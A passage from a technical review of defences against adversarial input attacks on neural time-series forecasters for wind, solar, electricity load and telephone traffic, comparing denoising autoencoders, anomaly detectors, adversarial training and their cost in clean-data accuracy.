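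Min and colleagues' companion study, *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, reports errors under attack for DAEs, and its results suggest that this problem is real. The study uses the same dataset, a similar LSTM and plain MI-FGSM attacks. The black-box attacker's substitute model is a simple recurrent network. One DAE was trained only at ε = 0.12, while a "multi-level" DAE was trained at increasing strengths from 0.01 to 0.21. The table gives the MAPE under upward attacks.

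| ε | White-box: none | White-box: DAE | White-box: multi-level | Black-box: none | Black-box: DAE | Black-box: multi-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.93% | 14.31% | 13.95% | 13.76% | 15.56% | 14.29% |
| 0.06 | 22.03% | 14.93% | 14.45% | 16.63% | 16.14% | 15.37% |
| 0.12 | 31.28% | 15.23% | 15.31% | 20.41% | 18.73% | 17.26% |
| 0.16 | 39.56% | 22.46% | 16.58% | 27.18% | 25.27% | 20.77% |
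| 0.21 | 49.05% | 29.11% | 18.68% | 33.82% | 32.15% | 24.42% |

Without a defence, the white-box attack is always more harmful than the black-box attack, but with either DAE the black-box attack is more harmful at every budget. An attacker with full knowledge of the defended system could reuse the black-box inputs, so the worst case for the multi-level DAE at ε = 0.21 is at least 24.42%, not 18.68%. It could be much higher, because neither attack took the DAE into account.

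Such an attack would have been easy to compute because the DAEs in the companion study use only linear layers. Once trained, each one multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds fixed offsets.

### How closely the tests matched the training

The DAE did better in the white-box tests because they used the same attack on the same frozen forecaster that had produced its training examples. At ε = 0.12, the single-strength DAE removed 87% of the white-box attack's damage but only 22% of the black-box attack's. At ε = 0.21, which is stronger than the attack it was trained on, it removed 55% and 8%.

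Training the DAE at several strengths helped considerably. At ε = 0.21, the multi-level DAE removed 84% of the white-box damage and 45% of the black-box damage. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since each strength had its own 50 passes through the data. A version that increased the strength in eight smaller steps did worse in most tests, which Min and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

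Under black-box attacks at ε = 0.01, every DAE raised the MAPE, from 13.76% to between 14.29% and 15.56%. Like adversarial training, DAEs can therefore make forecasts less accurate when attacks are weak.

The black-box test in the main study was easier to pass than the one in the companion study. Its substitute was an LSTM almost identical to the target, and the attacks kept about 86% of their white-box effect at the largest budget. With the simple recurrent network as the substitute, they kept 58%. Attacks computed on a near-copy of the forecaster probably resemble the DAE's training examples more closely, so the DAE's success in the main study doesn't show how it would handle a less familiar attack.

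Each DAE in the main study also trained only on attacks that push the forecast in one direction. An operator doesn't know which direction an attacker will choose, so a practical DAE would need examples of both.

### Was the comparison with adversarial training fair?

Min and colleagues describe adversarial training as retraining the forecaster on a mix of clean and attacked samples. They don't mention computing new attacks as the weights change. Unlike Heinrich and colleagues, whom they cite for the method, they probably used a fixed set of attacked examples, which is a weaker form of adversarial training.

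It is also unclear whether the white-box attacks on the adversarially trained forecasters used those forecasters' own gradients. If they did, adversarial training was tested against an attack designed for the defended model, while the DAE was tested against one that did not account for the defence. If they did not, neither defence was tested against an attack that accounted for it. Either way, the results don't show which defence is more robust.

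The errors on clean inputs are better evidence because they don't depend on any attack. The DAEs raised clean MAPE by about 0.5 points and adversarial training raised it by more than 1.6. But this gap may reflect the settings as much as the methods. Training only at ε = 0.2 is hard on a forecaster that has to respond to real changes in its inputs. In the companion study, the single-strength DAE raised clean MAPE by 1.11 points, more than twice as much as the DAEs in the main study.

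### What one turbine can show

The experiment shows that a DAE can undo most of the effect of a familiar attack on one LSTM with little loss of clean accuracy. The five runs reduce the influence of random starting weights, but they don't test other turbines or weather conditions. Min and colleagues report no spread between runs, so the differences of 0.1 points or less among the four DAEs may be chance. The data cover about 245 days, with roughly 49 for testing. If those 49 days are consecutive, they may cover little more than one season.

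MAPE adds to the uncertainty because it is undefined when the true output is zero. In *SDWPF*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) report zero output in about 29% of records in the dataset's longer, two-year version. In about 23% of records, the output the wind would have produced is unknown, often because operators had stopped the turbine for maintenance or to protect the grid. They advise excluding these records from any evaluation. Min and colleagues don't explain how they treated them, although MAPE is the only measure they give for the defences.

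Stopped turbines could also be a problem for the DAE itself. If it has learned the usual relation between wind and power, it might "correct" a real shutdown, when the wind is strong but the turbine produces no power. Such mistakes could easily go unnoticed in the average clean error over a few weeks, but a test on hours when operators had stopped the turbine would reveal them.

All 134 turbines in SDWPF are the same model at the same site, so testing on all of them would still cover only one kind of machine. *A Physics-Guided Graph Transformer for Short-Term SCADA-Based Multi-Turbine Wind Power Forecasting* also retrains and evaluates its forecaster on 14 turbines of another make at a second wind farm. It tests no attacks, but a DAE could be retrained and evaluated in the same way, with new attacks computed at each site.

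## Detecting attacked inputs and replacing them

A filter or a denoising autoencoder changes every window, including the clean ones. With a detector, the defence can change only suspicious windows, so most clean readings reach the forecaster unchanged. How well this preserves accuracy depends on how many clean windows the detector wrongly flags and what replaces them.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

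The detector gives each window x a score s(x), which should be higher for attacked windows, and compares it with a threshold τ:

$$\tilde{x}=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau\\ R(x) & \text{if } s(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

The detection score may be the output of a trained classifier, or simply the gap between the newest reading and the forecast made for it one step earlier. The sanitisation step R either repairs the input window, for instance with a denoising autoencoder, or replaces it with other data, such as an earlier window.

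Engineers can set the threshold τ using clean data alone. If 95% of clean validation windows score below τ, the false-alarm rate will be about 5% as long as the data keep behaving the same way. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, set a threshold this way for pretrained, non-recurrent time-series models. Their detector checks whether a model's forecasts stay consistent when it is given shortened versions of the same input. However, engineers can't tell from clean data how many attacks will score below the threshold.

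When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose an attacker alters 10 of 1,000 input windows, and the detector catches 90% of the attacked windows but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance.

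The detector's effect on the average forecast error depends on the quality of the replacements. Suppose the average error is 2% on clean windows and 8% on attacked ones, which gives 2.06% overall without a detector. The detector raises the overall average to 2.12% if the error on replaced windows is 4%, but lowers it to 2.04% if that error is 2.5%. The break-even point is about 2.9%. An operator might still accept a slightly worse average to avoid nine large errors.

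The clean windows that a detector wrongly flags tend to be the most unusual ones, which are the hardest to replace well. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the forecaster still has to deal with both missed anomalies and false alarms, and uses adversarial training to prepare it for attacked data.

Studies often summarise a detector with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

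$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The detector in the example has an F1 of 0.26, but this would rise to 0.92 if half of the windows were attacked. A high F1 from a test with many attacks therefore doesn't mean that most alarms will be real when attacks are rare.

### One-class detection at a solar plant

Santana, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, protected two models that forecast the output of a solar plant at a Brazilian university. One was an LSTM and the other a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which is not recurrent. The plant records its output every 15 minutes. They trained the models on data from December 2019 to June 2020 and tested them on the next two months.

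Their scheme reduces each window to 11 numbers. Seven are simple statistics: the minimum, mean, median, maximum and standard deviation, and the ratios of the mean and the minimum to the maximum. The other four, which include entropy and the Hurst exponent, describe how regular the series is and how long its fluctuations persist.

A one-class classifier, trained only on clean windows, then tests whether the 11 numbers look normal. Santana and colleagues tried a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the clean examples, and the local outlier factor (LOF), which checks whether a window lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. When the classifier flags a window, the forecaster receives the last accepted window instead.

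The attacker in these tests has access to much of the training data but not to the forecaster, so it computes FGSM perturbations on a logistic regression model. It perturbs random windows, every other window, or several windows in a row. The detectors' average F1 was close to 0.9, and the best results were 0.96 for LOF and 0.93 for the SVM.

The table gives the RMSE in watts. Without an attack or a detector, it was 1,370 for the LSTM and 1,388 for the TCN.

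| ε | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, SVM | LSTM, LOF | TCN, no detector | TCN, SVM | TCN, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,466 | 2,434 | 2,427 | 4,539 | 2,088 | 2,009 |
| 0.10 | 4,357 | 2,144 | 2,116 | 3,161 | 1,764 | 1,719 |
| 0.15 | 6,427 | 2,198 | 2,162 | 11,262 | 1,729 | 1,662 |
| 0.20 | 8,213 | 2,921 | 2,146 | 14,746 | 2,358 | 1,687 |

The detector prevented most of the damage from the stronger attacks but barely helped the LSTM at ε = 0.05. From ε = 0.10 upwards, the LSTM's error with LOF stayed nearly constant, at more than 50% above the clean error. Missed attacks would normally do more damage as ε grows, so most of this remaining error probably comes from the replacement windows. The paper's conclusion gives 77.6% as the worst remaining increase in error, but its results include one of 113%, for the LSTM with the SVM at ε = 0.20.

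Santana and colleagues suggest that replacement suits the LSTM less because it breaks the sequence of readings. This would be true if the LSTM carries its memory from one window to the next. If it resets its memory for each window, it receives an unbroken but outdated sequence, just as the TCN does.

The test's attack patterns made the defence's task easier. When the attack hit every other window, the previous window was clean and only 15 minutes old. Attacks on consecutive windows lasted only three or four windows at a time. However, an attacker who falsifies a stored reading affects every window that contains it. With a look-back window of one day, a detector that flagged all of those windows would leave the forecaster using the same old data for 24 hours.

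The perturbations were probably also uniform. A logistic regression with one output depends only on a single weighted sum of its inputs, so FGSM always produces the same pattern of signs or its opposite. Gradients from the LSTM itself would give more varied perturbations, which might be harder to detect.

There are no results for clean data with the detector switched on, so the harm from false alarms is unknown. It could be considerable for the SVM. The SVM's main setting, ν, is roughly the share of training windows that fall outside the boundary, and Santana and colleagues tried no value below 0.1. Even at that value, about 10% of clean windows might trigger an alarm.

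### A classifier and a denoiser for telephone traffic

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) repaired flagged windows instead of replacing them. They forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile base stations in Milan, using seven weeks of data for training and one for testing. The forecaster has two LSTM layers, with layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), followed by an output layer. It takes only three readings as input, from 1, 2 and 24 hours before the hour it predicts.

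In Ilbert and colleagues' defence, a convolutional classifier decides whether a window is attacked. If so, a denoising autoencoder corrects it before the ordinary LSTM makes the forecast. A second version has no autoencoder and sends flagged windows to an adversarially trained LSTM. The attacks are ten-step PGD with ε from 0.1 to 0.4 of the range of traffic in the training data. They change inputs at forecast time, and the ordinary LSTM trains on clean data, so they aren't poisoning attacks, although Ilbert and colleagues call them that.

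The table gives the mean squared error on clean data and on data in which the attacker has changed all three readings in every window. The training attacks had ε = 0.2 for the classifier and ε = 0.3 for the denoiser and the adversarially trained LSTM.

| ε | Undefended | Adversarial training | Classifier and denoiser | Classifier and second LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 | 0.0234 |
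| 0.1 | 0.0360 | 0.0532 | 0.0327 | 0.0360 |
| 0.2 | 0.0678 | 0.0555 | 0.0553 | 0.0600 |
| 0.3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 | 0.0889 |
| 0.4 | 0.1737 | 0.0605 | 0.1014 | 0.1112 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean windows, but the version with the denoiser raised the clean error by only 9%. If all of that increase came from the flagged windows, denoising added about 0.004 to the error of each. Sending the same windows to the adversarially trained LSTM added about 0.016, four times as much. A good method of repairing flagged windows can therefore compensate for a detector that raises many false alarms on clean data.

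The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. The abstract mentions two existing adversarial training algorithms, but the tables include only one, and the forecaster it produced was very weak. The scaled traffic has an average standard deviation of 0.26, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 0.068, not much worse than this forecaster's 0.051. The forecaster may not have trained for long enough, because Ilbert and colleagues updated its weights only once per pass through the data, 15 times in total. The attacks used to train it also came from the undefended LSTM, so they did not adapt as the forecaster's weights changed.

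This affects the paper's claim that its best system's error on attacked data is up to 2.51 times lower than that of existing methods. The figure matches a test at ε = 0.1 in which the attacker changed two readings in a fifth of the windows. The undefended LSTM had an even lower error in that test, 0.0195 compared with 0.0204 for the classifier and denoiser. It also did best whenever the attacker changed only one reading in a fifth of the windows. With so few attacks, false alarms added more error than the repairs removed.

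The classifier's accuracy is also hard to explain. With one reading changed at ε = 0.3, it was right about 61% of the time on clean data and 68% when every window was attacked. If it classified each window separately, its accuracy with half the windows attacked should be about 64%, halfway between the two. The measured figure was 83%, so its output for a window probably depended on the other windows in the test. Batch normalisation, which the classifier uses, can cause this if it rescales each window using statistics from the whole batch. A detector that receives windows one at a time might be much less accurate.

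The classifier performed worst when the attacker changed all three readings. When every window was attacked this way, it caught an average of 42% of them, according to slides by Ilbert and colleagues. It also flags 39% of clean windows, so this is hardly better than chance. Changing all three readings usually just shifts the whole window up or down, which leaves few signs of tampering.

### Detect, repair and audit

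*Detect, Repair and Audit* by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) presents a newer form of the pipeline. Its forecasters, TimesFM and TimeLLM, are large pretrained models, not recurrent networks. One of its attacks searches for harmful changes by querying the forecaster, and the other generates realistic anomalies; neither is FGSM or PGD. The results are therefore evidence about detecting and repairing inputs, but not about LSTMs under gradient-sign attack.

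The detector splits the window in two, forecasts the later part from the earlier part, and compares the result with the recorded values, because it can't check a forecast against future readings. Six small models each assess one kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast or the error in this test. A coordinating network combines their scores and accepts or rejects the window. All seven train together by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and computing time.

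The best version had an F1 between 0.92 and 1.00 across three electricity datasets and both attacks, while other versions scored as low as 0.78. In a comparison of ways to combine the six scores, the best detector caught 96.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. But if only 1% of windows were attacked, it would produce about 22 false alarms for every 10 correct detections.

Rejected windows go to a repair stage based on the wavelet transform, which splits a series into a slow component and four levels of faster detail. The system shrinks each detail coefficient c towards zero by a threshold λ:

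$$\tilde{c}=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,0)$$

To choose the threshold λ for each level, the system finds the most similar clean window in the same customer's history and adjusts the thresholds so that the repaired window resembles it. Unlike the solar scheme, it never replaces the live window with the old one. If even the closest match is too different, the system skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that demand will stay at its recent level.

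Shi and colleagues measure repairs by relative squared error, which divides the squared difference from the clean window by the clean window's squared variation around its mean. Repair reduced this error by 35% to 83%, but it remained above 1.5 on all three datasets under both attacks. A flat line at the clean window's mean would score exactly 1, so by this measure the repaired inputs were still far from the originals. The forecasts still improved in every case, with relative squared error falling by 39% to 89% for TimeLLM and by 9% to 45% for TimesFM.

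Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and at most 14.5, within the 16-millisecond limit that Shi and colleagues took from an industry standard. Their auditing stage works separately from the forecasts. A language-model agent reads device logs for signs of an intrusion and cites the relevant lines, and a human decides what to do. On data from a simulated power grid, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alerts over 180 normal periods.

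### Slow drifts, real extremes and stale data

A detector that looks for sudden changes can miss a gradual one. Suppose it flags any reading that differs from the previous forecast by more than 0.05, and the forecaster is the one-unit example, $h_t=0.8\,h_{t-1}+0.2\,x_t$, running continuously on a constant series. An attacker who adds 0.1 at once triggers the alarm. If the attacker instead adds another 0.009 at each step, the forecast follows the readings upwards and the gap never exceeds

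$$\frac{0.009}{0.2}=0.045$$

After 34 steps, the readings are 0.3 too high and the forecast is about 0.27 too high, but no alarm has gone off. A detector that updates its model of normal data using recently accepted windows could drift in the same way. *Descriptive Analytics-Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting*, which addresses long stretches of false load data, warns that a coordinated attack can make existing outlier detectors ineffective. However, after FGSM training, Madabhushi and Dewri's household alarm system caught most gradual surges.

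A genuine extreme event, such as a record heatwave, may look like an attack, and replacing its readings with last week's milder ones would make the load forecast too low. Shi and colleagues measured how their repair stage performed in unfamiliar conditions, counting a repair as harmful if it increased the forecast error by more than 1%.

| Condition | Reduction in input error | Flagged windows repaired | Repairs that did harm |
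|---|---|---|---|
| Same season | 61.8% | 94.2% | 2.1% |
| Another customer's history | 45.6% | 78.4% | 6.8% |
| Different season | 42.8% | 72.6% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 29.4% | 55.1% | 9.7% |

During rare events, the system repaired only about half of the flagged windows, and harmful repairs were more than four times as common as under normal conditions. Skipping the repair when no past window is similar enough reduced harmful repairs from 5.4% to 2.1% in the same-season test. But the persistence forecast used instead could also be poor when demand is changing quickly.

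Information from outside the load series may help to separate a real event from an attack. *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification‐Based Load Forecasting Tool* (2025) uses a classifier to distinguish load changes during the pandemic from cyberattacks, and its forecasts take account of government orders and the severity of the outbreak. For a heatwave, temperatures from an independent weather service could help, provided the attacker can't alter those too.

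Replacing attacked inputs with old data works worst when the series is changing fast. Suppose a solar plant's output rises by 5% of capacity every 15 minutes on a clear morning, and the forecaster repeats the newest reading in its input window. The next forecast is 5% of capacity too low if the window is current, and 25% of capacity too low if the window is an hour old.

If the forecaster predicts several steps ahead, operators can avoid part of this error by keeping the forecast made from the last accepted window and using its value for the correct time, rather than treating that window as current. A forecast of the next eight quarter-hours would cover up to seven rejected windows in a row. It would include the expected morning rise, but not clouds that arrived after the last accepted reading.

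## What the defences cost in accuracy on clean data

Attacks on most forecasters are likely to be rare, so a small rise in error on clean data can outweigh a large reduction in error under attack. Part of that rise is unavoidable, as the example of a forecaster with a single input shows.

### The trade-off in a linear forecaster

As shown earlier, if a linear forecaster predicts the weighted sum w·x, the largest squared error that an attacker with a budget of ε can cause is

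$$\big(|w\cdot x-y|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)^2$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Averaged over many windows, this becomes

$$\text{clean error}+2\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\times\text{mean absolute miss}+\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_1^2$$

The last two terms penalise large weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial training with the lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the squared error. On medical data from 442 patients, the two methods produced almost the same weights over a wide range of settings, and both set some weights to exactly zero.

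Suppose the only input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true value y is x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the forecast is wx, with w at least 0, its misses have variance

$$s^2=(1-w)^2+0.25$$

The average absolute miss is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average squared error under attack is

$$s^2+2\varepsilon w s\sqrt{2/\pi}+\varepsilon^2w^2$$

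Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derive the general version for many inputs and an attack with a limited L2 norm. At ε = 0.5, the example gives these errors:

| Weight | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

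A weight of 1 (y = x) is best on clean data, while a weight of about 0.73 is best under attack. More data would not remove this conflict, because the clean error of 0.25 at a weight of 1 comes entirely from unpredictable noise, and any other forecaster, linear or not, does worse on clean data. Javanmard and colleagues show that the trade-off remains for linear models even with unlimited data and computing power.

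The first gains in robustness add little error on clean data. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.9 raises the clean error by 0.01 and lowers the attacked error by 0.07. Cutting it further to 0.7 raises the clean error by another 0.08 but lowers the attacked error by only another 0.04. Training on attacked inputs alone, as Heinrich and colleagues did, pushes a forecaster towards this second range, where clean error rises more than attacked error falls. Mixing in clean examples keeps it from going as far.

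Robust training at large budgets can make a forecaster useless. In this example, once ε exceeds about 1.12, the best weight under attack is zero, so the forecast no longer depends on the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the exact condition. For a single normally distributed input, the threshold for ε is about 1.25 times the product of the input's standard deviation and its correlation with the true value.

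### What carries over to an LSTM

For small changes to a window, an LSTM behaves much like a linear forecaster whose weights are the slopes $\partial f/\partial x_t$. Its worst squared error is then roughly

$$\Big(|f(x)-y|+\varepsilon\sum_t\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\Big|\Big)^2$$

Adversarial training pushes the LSTM towards smaller slopes, so its forecast changes less when a reading changes. Where the correct forecast depends on that reading, the LSTM underreacts to genuine changes.

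Unlike a linear forecaster, an LSTM can have a different slope with respect to its inputs in each window. Suppose a machine's power use is always close to 0.2 when idle and 0.8 when running, and the machine stays in the same state for the next hour. If an attacker changes the reading by 0.1, the forecast of a linear model with a weight of 1 also changes by 0.1. A nonlinear model can predict 0.2 for every reading below 0.5 and 0.8 for every reading above it. The same attack has no effect on this model, which loses almost no accuracy on clean data.

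*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that robust training reduces accuracy because the model is too simple. That explanation fits the machine but not the single-input example, where the readings leave no gap for the forecast to change safely. Wind speed and electricity load also take nearly every value in their range, so a larger LSTM probably can't avoid all of the loss in accuracy.

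An LSTM can be robust even with large weights, because a very large weight can hold a gate near 0 or 1, where the function σ is almost flat and small changes in the input have little effect. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the link between adversarial training and weight penalties to kernel methods, which can fit curved relationships. For an LSTM, the formula above is an approximation that becomes less reliable as ε grows.

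### The costs that researchers have measured

The table gives errors before and after each defence. The German wind model is the only one that isn't recurrent. The error measures differ between studies, so only the percentage changes are even roughly comparable.

| Study | Forecaster and error measure | Defence | ε | Clean error | Change in clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
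| Heinrich and colleagues | Wind-farm LSTM, RMSE (% of capacity) | Adversarial training | 0.15 | 12.90 → 13.24 | +3% | 15.30 → 14.99 |
| Heinrich and colleagues | German wind CNN, RMSE (% of capacity) | Adversarial training | 0.15 | 5.24 → 6.22 | +19% | 46.18 → 7.77 |
| Min and colleagues | Wind-turbine LSTM, MAPE (%) | Adversarial training, upward attacks | 0.2 | 12.02 → 13.70 | +14% | 57.91 → charted only |
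| Min and colleagues | Wind-turbine LSTM, MAPE (%) | Denoising autoencoder, upward attacks | 0.2 | 12.02 → 12.48 | +4% | 57.91 → charted only |
| Ilbert and colleagues | Telephone-traffic LSTM, MSE | Adversarial training | 0.3 | 0.0173 → 0.0509 | +194% | 0.1145 → 0.0579 |
| Ilbert and colleagues | Telephone-traffic LSTM, MSE | Classifier and denoiser | 0.3 | 0.0173 → 0.0188 | +9% | 0.1145 → 0.0760 |
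| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* | Household-power LSTM, RMSE | Adversarial training with BIM | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.0764 → 0.0802 | +5% | 0.2907 → 0.0949 |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* | Hard-disk LSTM, RMSE | Adversarial training with BIM | 3 to 11, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 0.0715 → 0.0129 | −82% | 0.2487 → 0.0130 |
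| *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* | Power-consumption LSTM, RMSE | Adversarial training with FGSM | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.03 → not reported | Unknown | 0.26 → 0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues | Road-traffic DeepVAR, quantile loss | Joint training with an attack generator | Half the largest past value | 0.228 → 0.184 | −20% | 0.464 → 0.197 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Road-traffic DeepAR, relative absolute error | Randomised smoothing | About 6% of each reading | 0.146 → 0.196 | +34% | 0.467 → 0.412 |

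The largest increase looks worse than it is because MSE squares each error. Tripling the MSE raises the RMSE by about 72%, which is still far more than the increases in the other studies.

The attack budget may explain much of that increase. Ilbert and colleagues trained with changes of up to 0.3 on traffic data with an average standard deviation of 0.26, so their ε was about 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the wind-farm LSTM. In the single-input example, an ε of 1.15 is large enough that the best robust forecaster ignores its input. The adversarially trained traffic LSTM was not much more accurate than always predicting the mean, so it came fairly close to ignoring its input too. The comparison is rough, because many of the traffic LSTM's training windows had only one or two altered readings and it may have had too little training.

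Two studies, one by Min and colleagues and one by Ilbert and colleagues, each compared adversarial training with input sanitisation on the same type of forecaster. In both, sanitisation harmed clean accuracy much less. But both used large perturbation budgets for adversarial training, and smaller ones might have narrowed the gap.

The table leaves out Nazeri and Pisu's low-pass filter and Santana and colleagues' solar-plant detector because neither study reports the error on clean data with the defence in place.

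### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay

Let C be the amount a defence adds to the clean error and G the amount it takes off the attacked error. If a share p of forecasts is under attack, the defence adds (1 − p)C to the average error and removes pG. The two are equal when

$$p=\frac{C}{C+G}$$

For the wind-farm LSTM of Heinrich and colleagues, C is 0.34 percentage points and G is 0.31:

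$$p=\frac{0.34}{0.34+0.31}\approx52\%$$

Adversarial training lowers this LSTM's average error only if attackers alter more than half of its forecasts. For the convolutional network that forecasts wind power for all of Germany, C is 0.98 and G is 38.41, so the break-even rate is about 2.5%, equivalent to about nine days of continuous attack a year.

The LSTM's break-even rate is uncertain because both differences are small. The rate would be 63% if the true gain under attack were 0.2 points, and 46% if the gain were 0.4 points. Either way, this LSTM would need to be under attack for much of the year for the defence to break even.

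These rates are right only if average error measures the harm, so that one error of 40 points is as bad as 40 errors of one point. For an operator whose emergency reserves cover small errors but not large ones, the single large error is worse. Weighting the squares of the average RMSEs instead counts large errors more heavily. This barely changes the LSTM's break-even rate, at about 49%, but cuts the convolutional network's to about 0.5%.

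An attacker can also strike when forecast errors are most expensive, for example when spare generation is short. If a point of error during an attack costs ten times as much as at other times, the LSTM's break-even rate falls to about 10%. For a real power system, a better calculation would use the cost of reserves and power cuts, with separate figures for forecasts that are too high and too low.

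Ilbert and colleagues tested forecasts with 20%, 50% and 100% of windows under attack, which allows a partial check of the formula. At ε = 0.3, with all three readings altered in each attacked window, adversarial training should have the same MSE as no defence when about 37% of windows are attacked. The measurements are consistent with this, as adversarial training did worse than no defence at 20% and better at 50%.

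For the classifier and denoiser, the formula gives a break-even rate of about 4%, but their measured benefit with 20% of windows attacked was smaller than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that a defence's effect on each window doesn't depend on how many others are attacked, but the classifier's accuracy changed with the share of attacked windows. A straight line between the results at 0% and 20% puts the break-even rate nearer 9%.

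Some defences make forecasts worse however often attacks occur. When the attacker changed only one of the three readings, the undefended LSTM had the lowest error at every ε from 0.1 to 0.4, even with every window under attack. These results use the classifier trained at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3, the undefended LSTM's MSE was 0.0372, compared with 0.0395 for the classifier and denoiser, and 0.0532 for adversarial training.

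*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* does not report clean error after adversarial training, so the defence's break-even attack rate cannot be calculated. If the power-consumption LSTM's clean error stayed at 0.03, the defence would reduce average error at any attack rate above zero. If it rose to 0.06, the same as the defended model's error under attack, the defence would reduce average error only when more than about 13% of forecasts were attacked.

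### Why adversarial training sometimes lowers clean error

The single-input example assumes that the undefended forecaster already has the best weight, 1. If it had instead overfitted a small training set and learned a weight of 1.3, its clean error would be 0.34 and its attacked error 1.37, and shrinking the weight to 1 would reduce both.

For each attack strength, *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) derives a level of error on clean data above which a linear model can become more robust without becoming less accurate. If a defence improves accuracy on clean data, the original model may therefore have been poor.

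Adversarial training acts as a regulariser by discouraging strong responses to accidental patterns in the training data, which matters most when data are scarce. In the linear models that Javanmard and colleagues analysed, it lowered clean error when there were fewer training examples than weights and raised it when examples were plentiful. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports a similar effect in a convolutional classifier with little training data. Fine-tuning on PGD examples raised its clean accuracy by 0.4%, which the researchers attribute to the extra variety in the data.

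The number of weights in an LSTM does not reliably predict how adversarial training will affect its accuracy on clean data. The wind-turbine forecaster of Min and colleagues had about 26,000 weights and fewer than 5,000 hours of training data, yet adversarial training made it less accurate on clean data. They had already used dropout and a penalty on large weights, so there may have been little overfitting left for adversarial training to reduce.

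The improvement in clean accuracy may not require training on attacks. On Liu and colleagues' road-traffic data, joint training with an attack generator reduced the clean loss by 20%, but training with random noise reduced it by 31%. Small differences may be due to chance, since two results for the jointly trained electricity model without an attack were 0.215 and 0.234, about 9% apart.

More data can also help directly. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites work that made two-layer networks more robust by adding unlabelled examples and having a model label them. Forecasters rarely have unlabelled examples to add, because the true value for each past window soon becomes known.

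The 82% fall in the hard-disk forecaster's clean error may come from the extra weight updates that result from adding attacked copies to the training data. The training errors in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* support this explanation. They fell from 0.1065 to 0.0285, even though the new training data included attacked examples. Regularisation usually raises training error, so this drop suggests that the original model needed more training. The comparison is imperfect because the 0.1065 figure averages ten rounds of cross-validation, some of which used much less data.

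The undefended hard-disk model's test error varied widely with the number of cross-validation rounds. The researchers kept the version with the lowest test error, although another version had a much lower validation error. The baseline of 0.0715 may therefore be partly due to chance, and a carefully tuned undefended model might have come much closer to 0.0129.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same hard-disk network on four datasets:

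- the original data
- six unaltered copies of the original data
- the original data and five copies with random changes
- the original data and five copies attacked with BIM

The random copies should use the same five budgets as the attacks, with each input moved by the full ε, up or down at random. Models trained on the last three datasets should receive the same number of weight updates. The model trained on the original data alone should continue training until its validation error stops falling. Each version needs several random starts, and the researchers should choose its settings without using the test data.

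If training on the original data alone now gives an error near 0.013, the published baseline was weak. If it takes six unaltered copies to reach that error, the improvement came from extra training. If it takes altered copies, and random changes work as well as BIM, the improvement came from regularisation. Only a further improvement with the attacked copies would show that the gradient-based attacks themselves made the forecaster more accurate on clean data.

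## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

How well a defence works depends on the error that remains under attack, which researchers can measure only for the attacks they try. If they reuse attacks made for the undefended forecaster, the defence will usually look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can study the defended system and compute new changes to the data.

### Three tests of increasing strength

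Let $f_0$ be the original forecaster, $f_1$ the forecaster after any retraining, and F the complete defended system, including any filter, denoiser or detector. All three tests feed attacked data to F, but they take the gradients from different models:

- reused attacked data: gradients from $f_0$
- fresh attacks on the forecaster alone: gradients from $f_1$
- attacks on the whole defended system, known as adaptive attacks: gradients from F

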